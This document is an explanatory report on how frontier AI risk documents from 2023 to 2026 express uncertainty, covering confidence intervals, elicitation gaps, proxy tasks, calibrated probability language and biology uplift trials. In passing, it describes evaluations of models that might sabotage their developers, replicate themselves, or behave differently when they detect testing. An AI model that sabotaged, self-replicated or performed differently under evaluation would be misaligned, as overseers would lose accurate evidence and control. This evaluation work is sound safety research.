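# How frontier AI risk documents have expressed uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

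## What are frontier AI risk documents, and what kinds of uncertainty do they face?

Frontier AI risk documents are public assessments of how dangerous the most capable AI models of the time, which the industry calls "frontier" models, are and how well their safeguards work. They deal mainly with catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with an AI model's help, or sabotage by an AI system inside the organisation that relies on it. Because there is little history of such events from which to estimate the risk, the assessments rely on tests, arguments and expert judgement, and much of the text is about what the writers do not know.

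### Who writes them, and for whom

AI developers produce the largest share of these documents. A system card (some companies say model card) is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The form is older than 2023, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, is a convenient starting point because it included a test for a catastrophic risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of this. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in 2024, included evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI presented the card as consistent with voluntary commitments it had made to the White House, so its readers included officials as well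 as researchers and customers.

Cards have since grown long, and they remain hard to compare. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. By contrast, xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6. Developers often test different things, and when two report the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), they may have used different tools or settings.

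A risk report goes further than a card by assessing how much catastrophic risk a model or a company's activities pose, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with an internal review and another by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The first regular report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February and covered all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a new report every three to six months. Within the company, the chief executive and a designated officer use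 the report to decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text.

Government institutes also write risk documents. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation, and publish summaries for officials, researchers and the public. The British institute published its first results in May 2024. Evaluators outside a company often get limited access to the model, little information about it and not much time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability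 Evaluations* that these limits can reduce both the rigour of outside evaluations and the confidence they deserve.

The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley, where governments backed a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its experts synthesise published research for policymakers and do not test models themselves. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, class it among efforts to map existing consensus. Bengio's panel also popularised the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on AI risks before the evidence is firm and waiting while harm may occur.

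### Threat models and capability thresholds

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with AI, and by which steps. In one of Anthropic's, individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain chemical or biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for these weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threat model gives the reason for the threshold, and testers then try to establish whether a model has reached it. Twelve companies published policies of this general kind after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these policies against established risk management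 practice and gave every company less than 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached.

The commitments attached to the thresholds have also changed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

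### Seven kinds of uncertainty

When the authors of such a document write that something is "uncertain", they may have quite different gaps in mind. Seven are worth keeping apart:

- Sampling error is the part of a score that is due to chance in which tasks, people or attempts the testers used. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly might manage 54 or 67 of another hundred that are just as hard.
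- Doubt about elicitation is doubt whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it (training it further) for the replication task, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-4*, so a better-prepared version might have gone further.
- Doubt about the proxy task is doubt whether a safe test predicts performance on the dangerous real task. A model may answer written questions about viruses well and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench.
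- Doubt about facts in the world covers such things as how many attackers there are and how well safeguards work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in the running of those filters.
- Doubt about the completeness of the threat model is doubt whether the authors have thought of every important route to harm. A developer that tests only for biological and cyber misuse gets no warning about a danger that fits neither heading.
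- Doubt about future models arises when an assessment has to hold beyond the models tested. Tests on the models in service in July give only indirect evidence about one that appears in November.
- Disagreement among experts remains when qualified people look at the same case and judge it differently. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

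Some problems fall under more than one heading. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can lead the model to perform below its ability, which is a failure of elicitation. It can also lead the model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so that the results accurately describe its behaviour in the tests but not outside them.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate. The estimate itself would have to state how much harm could occur and how likely it is, which requires facts about attackers, their targets and the path from one step to the next. The paper criticizes public attempts to estimate AI risk because most stop at measuring what models can do.

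Completeness is the hardest item on the list to address. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on AI risk analysis, borrows two ideas from economics to describe the problem. Frank Knight wrote in 1921 of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. John Kay and Mervyn King's "radical uncertainty" is worse, because people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. *Dark Speculation* points out that regulators of a new drug usually know where to look for trouble, while regulators of frontier AI often do not. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw a similar contrast with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail. They write that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the numbers that would go into them, and that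 analysts usually convey this through narrative, without explicit probabilities. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the thing itself. For example, someone who knows everything about a fair die still can't predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more evidence can in principle reduce. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Assurance 2.0, a method of building safety arguments. The method uses theories that describe both kinds of uncertainty and carry them through the argument.

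Most of the seven items are epistemic. Touzet and colleagues say the same of AI risk in general, which they attribute partly to scarce historical data and outside researchers' lack of access, and partly to how the models are made. Developers fit billions of internal values to data, so they have no design that specifies what each part does and from which they could predict the model's behaviour.

Sampling error comes closest to pure chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. That variation is aleatory, but the tester's ignorance of the model's true average is epistemic, and asking another thousand questions would reduce it. Uncertainty about facts in the world is also mixed. An investigator could in principle find out how many groups are now trying to build a weapon, but whether one of them succeeds next year depends partly on luck. Disagreement among experts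 is perhaps better seen as a symptom of ignorance than as another kind of ignorance. It still deserves its own entry because a company that publishes one agreed judgement doesn't show readers how divided its experts were.

The split matters because the standard statistical tool, the confidence interval, accounts only for sampling error, which is a small part of the problem. A confidence interval is a range around a measured score, computed so that such ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Adding more test questions does not correct for a badly chosen proxy task.

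Risk scientists often describe uncertainty that comes from ignorance with subjective probabilities, which express a degree of belief. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple example in which an evaluator puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at a single figure such as 40%. This range looks like a confidence interval, but it comes from judgement and carries no guarantee about how often such ranges would contain the true value in repeated studies. The paper also recommends that evaluators describe the knowledge behind their estimate and how strong that knowledge is.

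### Likelihood and confidence

That recommendation rests on the distinction between likelihood and confidence, which ordinary language blurs. Likelihood is how probable a writer judges an event to be, while confidence is how well the evidence supports that judgement, whether the likelihood is high or low. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate but should raise the second person's considerably. Similarly, a judgement that "the risk is low" can be based on years of good evidence or on a week of hurried tests.

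Calibrated language consists of words for likelihood or confidence that have fixed, published definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one such system. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its present form, and the panel kept the approach for its sixth assessment (IPCC, *Box 1.1, Figure 1*, caption). British intelligence analysts have another system, the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which also has seven main terms, like the IPCC's. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (UK government, 2025) describes it.

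| IPCC term | Probability | PHIA term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
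| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |

The rows match only roughly. IPCC bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely", while PHIA ranges have gaps between them. An event with a 3% chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale but a "remote chance" on the PHIA scale, where "unlikely" means about one in three or four. A reader who doesn't know which scale a document uses can badly misjudge the probability it describes.

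Neither scale distinguishes low probabilities finely enough for catastrophic risks. A one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-million chance are both "remote". Mastrandrea and colleagues partly address this problem by preferring figures to words where there is enough information, and by asking authors to report on the extremes of a distribution, since improbable outcomes can matter a great deal. They also warn that readers may interpret the same likelihood word differently when the consequences seem larger.

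Both systems treat confidence separately from probability. IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Under the guidance, they must not read that scale as a probability. "About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, so authors may not use it to mean that they do not know.

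British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as High, Moderate or Low, based on the information behind it, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They add a short statement explaining the source of the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how more work could reduce it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* require analysts who use other probability words to explain them.

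British officials already use the yardstick for threats that resemble AI misuse. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the national risk register, they use it to score the likelihood of terrorist and cyber attacks over two years, weighing attackers' intent against their capability. Published definitions do not guarantee good practice, though. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied their framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

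### One sentence taken apart

A hypothetical risk document contains the sentence "The model scored 60% on the test, so the risk is low." The test consisted of 100 written questions about handling dangerous pathogens.

With 100 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The testers may also have allowed only one attempt per question and no search tools, in which case the model's best performance could be well above that range. The test measures what a model knows through written answers, while the threat model concerns a person growing and spreading a pathogen. The sentence also omits a human expert's score, without which readers can't tell whether 60% is weak or alarming.

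A conclusion about risk drawn from a model's test score also depends on unstated facts about the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, that this help raises each person's chance of success by between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and that safeguards let through between 1% and 10% of them. Multiplying the low figures gives one additional successful attack every 100,000 years, and multiplying the high figures gives one every ten years. The test score helps estimate only the increase in each person's chance of success. Uncertainty about the other two factors accounts for a factor of 1,000 in the 10,000-fold range.

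All of this assumes that the threat model is complete. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a model that gives poor help to a lone novice might still save a trained team months of work. "The risk is low" also doesn't specify whether the claim applies only to this model or to the next one as well. A second group of experts, given the same score, might call the risk moderate.

An author could say much of this briefly. A British intelligence analyst who judged the chance to be under 5% could write that there is a remote chance of such an attack within two years, rate the confidence Low, and name the untested laboratory step as the main reason. An IPCC author with the same evidence would probably give no likelihood, because under IPCC guidance authors should have high or very high confidence before assigning a likelihood to an event. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low,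 they should report the limited evidence and low agreement instead.

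## How do they report the statistical error in test scores?

Developers were slow to report sampling error, even though it is the easiest kind of uncertainty to quantify. The calculation is short and needs only the test results.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Most capability tests produce a pass rate, the share of tasks that the model completes correctly. Its standard error is the typical distance between the pass rate on one sample of tasks and the rate the model would reach over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If a model attempts n unrelated tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error is

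√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

A model that passes 12 of 20 tasks scores 60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points and an interval from about 39% to 81%. A model that passes 120 of 200 also scores 60%, but its standard error is about 3.5 points and its interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower.

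The formula fails in the case where safety testers would most like to use it, when a model passes none of the dangerous tasks. If a model passes 0 of 20, then p = 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the score were exact. But a model with a true pass rate of 14% would fail all 20 tasks about 5% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with any true rate up to roughly 14%.

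Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for reporting standard errors alongside AI test scores. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite pool of similar questions. If the test has many questions, a confidence interval based on the standard error then describes the model's skill on the whole pool. But the pool is imaginary, and experts who write 50 questions about virology choose topics they know. No formula can measure how far those topics differ from the ones an attacker would need.

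### Related questions and repeated attempts

The formula also requires the questions to be unrelated, but in many tests some of them are related. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the dozen provide less information than twelve unrelated questions would. Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, account for this by adding a term for how strongly the scores within each group of questions are correlated.

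Miller computed both kinds of error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the simple error was 0.44, so the score was only about as precise as one from 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment added only about 10%, so analysts have to calculate it for each test. Suppose the 200 tasks in the example above were 20 tasks in ten near-identical versions each, and the model passes either all the versions of a task or none. Then 120 passes out of 200 give no more precise an estimate than 12 out of 20, and the interval is again 39% to 81%.

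Repeated attempts cause the same problem. Twenty tasks with ten attempts each also yield 200 results, but attempts at the same task share its difficulty. Testers can account for this by averaging the attempts on each task and then computing the standard error across the 20 averages. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance (the square of the standard error) with K attempts per task is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one attempt. Two attempts cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five-ninths, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Under these assumptions, 20 tasks with ten attempts each give a margin of about 14 points on either side of the score, while pooling all 200 results gives a misleading 7. A reader who sees "±7" on a system card therefore needs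 to know whether the margin accounts for the choice of tasks or only for chance between attempts.

The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so when comparing two models, Miller recommends computing the error on the question-by-question differences, which usually makes it smaller. In an invented example, one model leads another by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. It trails by 3.1 points on 164 coding questions, with an interval from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The coding gap is larger, but it could be due to chance because its interval includes zero. A small test can easily miss a real increase in capability, which matters when a developer describes a new model as no more capable than the last.

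### What system cards print

Miller observed that in late 2024 developers commonly put the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models was a notable exception and gave simple confidence intervals for a number of general tests. But some of the intervals were probably too narrow, because the reading tests had related questions. Others were too wide, because Meta applied the pass-or-fail formula to tests that award partial credit.

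The record on dangerous-capability results is more limited. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 card reported its self-replication finding in words, with no pass rate that could be given a confidence interval. By 2025 there were many more scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the organisations that publish such results and base important claims about risk on them, but it found little consistency in the details reported. Reports frequently omitted basic information about methods, and some lacked a human score for comparison or called a model better than the average human without saying which humans.

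One example from McCaslin and colleagues is OpenAI's o3 card of April 2025. OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with results on the original version. Anthropic's Claude 4 card of the same year described a controlled trial of AI help in planning to acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such trials lose value if outsiders can't examine the methods. xAI did not publish its first extensive card, for Grok 4.6, until August 2026.

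Many readers also see the scores second-hand. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 model cards from nine developers into trading cards. The trading card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, without a margin of error.

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its main requests on sample size and error are these:

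- The report gives the number of unique questions the model faced. If the testers used only part of a longer test, it also gives the full length and how they chose the part.
- Scores come with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
- A human baseline comes with an account of who the people were and how the testers recruited them. Without a baseline, the report explains why and offers another point of comparison.
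- The report names the score that would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, if there is one, and states whether the developer fixed it before the test.

The last request makes the others more useful. One of the paper's sample answers treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. Suppose the test has 50 questions and the model gets 27 right. Its score of 54% is below the cut-off, but the interval runs from about 40% to 68%. The whole interval would fall below 60% only if the model got 23 or fewer right.

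Graders give a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. To check the wording and consistency of the criteria, McCaslin and colleagues tried the system on several existing reports, and five people independently graded two recent ones using a late draft. The graded report shown in the paper is a stylised example. A high grade would mean only that a report discloses enough for outsiders to judge it, so a developer could earn one by fully describing a poor test.

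### METR's time horizons

METR publishes its best-known capability measure, the 50% time horizon, with uncertainty intervals. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

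METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the calculation. Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and analysts fit a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

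METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Drawing families first accounts for the similarity between tasks, which come from only about 80 families.

METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours. The interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from a little under half the estimate to more than five times it. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

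The lopsidedness comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To find where success drops to 50%, analysts need plenty of tasks that the model fails. The suite had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so a bootstrap sample that happens to omit the failures produces a curve that crosses 50% far beyond the longest task METR tested. METR said the high upper bound for Opus 4.5 probably did not reflect the model's real ability. A reader who took the 66-hour upper bound for Opus 4.6 as a plausible worst case would partly be mistaking a limit of the test for the model's ability.

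A few tasks can also change the central estimate. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop was almost entirely due to its high scores on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The notice is arguably more helpful than a very wide interval, because readers learn where the measurements become unreliable. METR published its next round of evidence in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks,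 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Results like this depend on the graders as well as the tasks, which is why reports following STREAM should also state how far human graders agreed.

### Two trials with human participants

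Tests of uplift measure how much a model's help improves people's performance, and their results also depend on which people chance puts in each group. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half the experts and half the students to use the internet alone, and the rest to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone then answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of ten. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

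None of these gains was statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is significant if a difference at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the model has no effect. Researchers who test many differences will find some by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there could be 50 tests, which would lower the threshold for each to 0.1%. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and so not applied the correction.

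Whether the result was statistically significant therefore depended on the significance threshold the analysts chose. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a real effect is missed, and OpenAI argued that missing an effect may be much the worse error when testing for dangerous capabilities. It also acknowledged that with 100 people the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI nonetheless states in its summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The average gains were mild, but such an insensitive trial is weak evidence that the true effect is no larger.

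*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people on laboratory work instead of written answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

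Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, AI help might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. The result shows no significant difference, but it does not establish that AI had no effect.

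The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a trial would miss even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference is 13.5 percentage points, and the standard-error formula gives an interval from about −2 to +29, which just includes zero. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

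Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They conclude that the AI models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. This is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the upper end is harder to call modest, because 2.6 times as many successful novices could matter a good deal in a bioweapons threat model.

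### Errors outside the interval

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon calculation, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The earlier confidence intervals did not account for this error, because METR had computed them with the same faulty method.

Even a correctly calculated interval leaves out the uncertainty from the analyst's choices, such as which curve to fit. METR tried other reasonable curves and found that they lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. In one experiment, the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks.

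The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, but the standard calculation treats the lengths as exact. Correcting for this might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times, which widened the intervals by only 14%. But if METR's human testers were consistently slower or faster than the right comparison group, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure.

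In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the time horizon as a unit of measurement. Data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems showed that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and an interval around a 30-minute estimate does not show this difference.

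The interval also doesn't account for tests that are too easy to tell new models apart, or for weak elicitation. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than light ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that more skilled users might have gained more, and caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

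## What do they say when a test may miss what a model can do?

A confidence interval applies only to the test as the testers ran it. The model might have scored higher under other conditions, and its score may have little bearing on whether it can do anything dangerous. Since 2023, developers have often acknowledged these gaps between score and ability, but they have seldom estimated their size.

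### Elicitation and lower bounds

A capability score depends on how the testers set the model up: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training for the task. If the best of ten set-ups gives a pass rate of 40%, an eleventh might still give 55%. Leaving aside luck and cheating, the reported score is therefore a lower bound: the model can do at least this well. Judging a model safe usually requires an upper bound, a level that nobody could get the model to exceed, and trying more set-ups never strictly proves one.

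An early example is the GPT-4 card of March 2023, which reports the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. The centre put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself, and gave it tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server. It found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but it had tested earlier versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, and that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. It said the centre would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, to judge the released model's abilities reliably. Because the centre had done neither, its test was more likely to understate GPT-4's ability than to overstate it. The only allowance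 for this in the card's summary is the word "probably", and OpenAI published the card before either experiment was done.

METR, which grew out of the centre's evaluation team, said more explicitly that its tests might not show the most a model could do. After testing OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in 2024, it reported that neither model outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". In January 2025 it said that limits in its tests also prevented it from setting robust bounds on what Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could do.

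Comparing a new model with an old one gets round the problem only if the elicitation gap is the same for both. If a test brings out 80% of the old model's ability and 50% of the new one's, both models can score 40 even though ability has risen from 50 to 80. Developers often make such comparisons. In the GPT-4.5 card of February 2025, OpenAI reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models, and added that it was still exploring what the model could do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it offered for general use.

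Refusals are a more ordinary cause of low scores. Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous tasks, so tests can miss abilities that an attacker might still reach by getting around the training. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions without that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, with looser safeguards on Mythos. Several of its biology scores come from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals had lowered the results. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe this significantly affected its conclusions, but did not say there how much it lowered the scores.

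Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports one measured elicitation gap. A scaffold is the software through which a model uses tools and works through a task. On one automated research test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one, so the standard result showed less than half of what the model could do. Nobody knows how much a better scaffold would add, or whether the gap would be similar on other tests.

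The same card includes something like a safety margin. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, and it found that some did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. For many dangerous-capability tests, it reported the score of the best snapshot, even if it released a different one. This is cautious, but it only covers differences between the snapshots. Anthropic tested them all with its own tools and prompts, and others might have produced higher scores.

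### Written answers and laboratory work

Proxy tasks raise the most doubt in biology. A realistic test there would be dangerous, so testers use written questions, plans on paper or harmless laboratory work instead. Written questions do not test for tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Much laboratory skill is of this kind, including the ability to notice that a cell culture looks unhealthy.

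OpenAI reported in 2023 that its red teamers, experts who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened their research by several hours compared with traditional search engines. It described information as only one "ingredient" of a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to get. It added that the red team had not set out to assess how likely anyone was to use the model to help build a weapon.

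By September 2026 models were doing far better on written tests. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. On two long planning tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. These scores may not reflect practical skill, since no expert in Anthropic's red-teaming exercises had yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed its threshold for known weapons. It found this difficult to judge with full confidence but applied the matching safeguards anyway.

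Anthropic plans to drop one test because it increasingly doubts that the results are "meaningful proxies" for whether a model's designs are biologically viable. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would pass the screening of gene-synthesis companies and still form a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. But the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not work, so the score is not a reliable lower bound on the model's ability.

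Exercises with human participants are closer to a real project, though they too usually end with a document. In one, five teams of one biologist and one AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant-disease specialist, but graders could not reliably tell those two teams' plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. In another, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help. Raters found their plans only marginally feasible because they had gaps in the protocols and practical matters.

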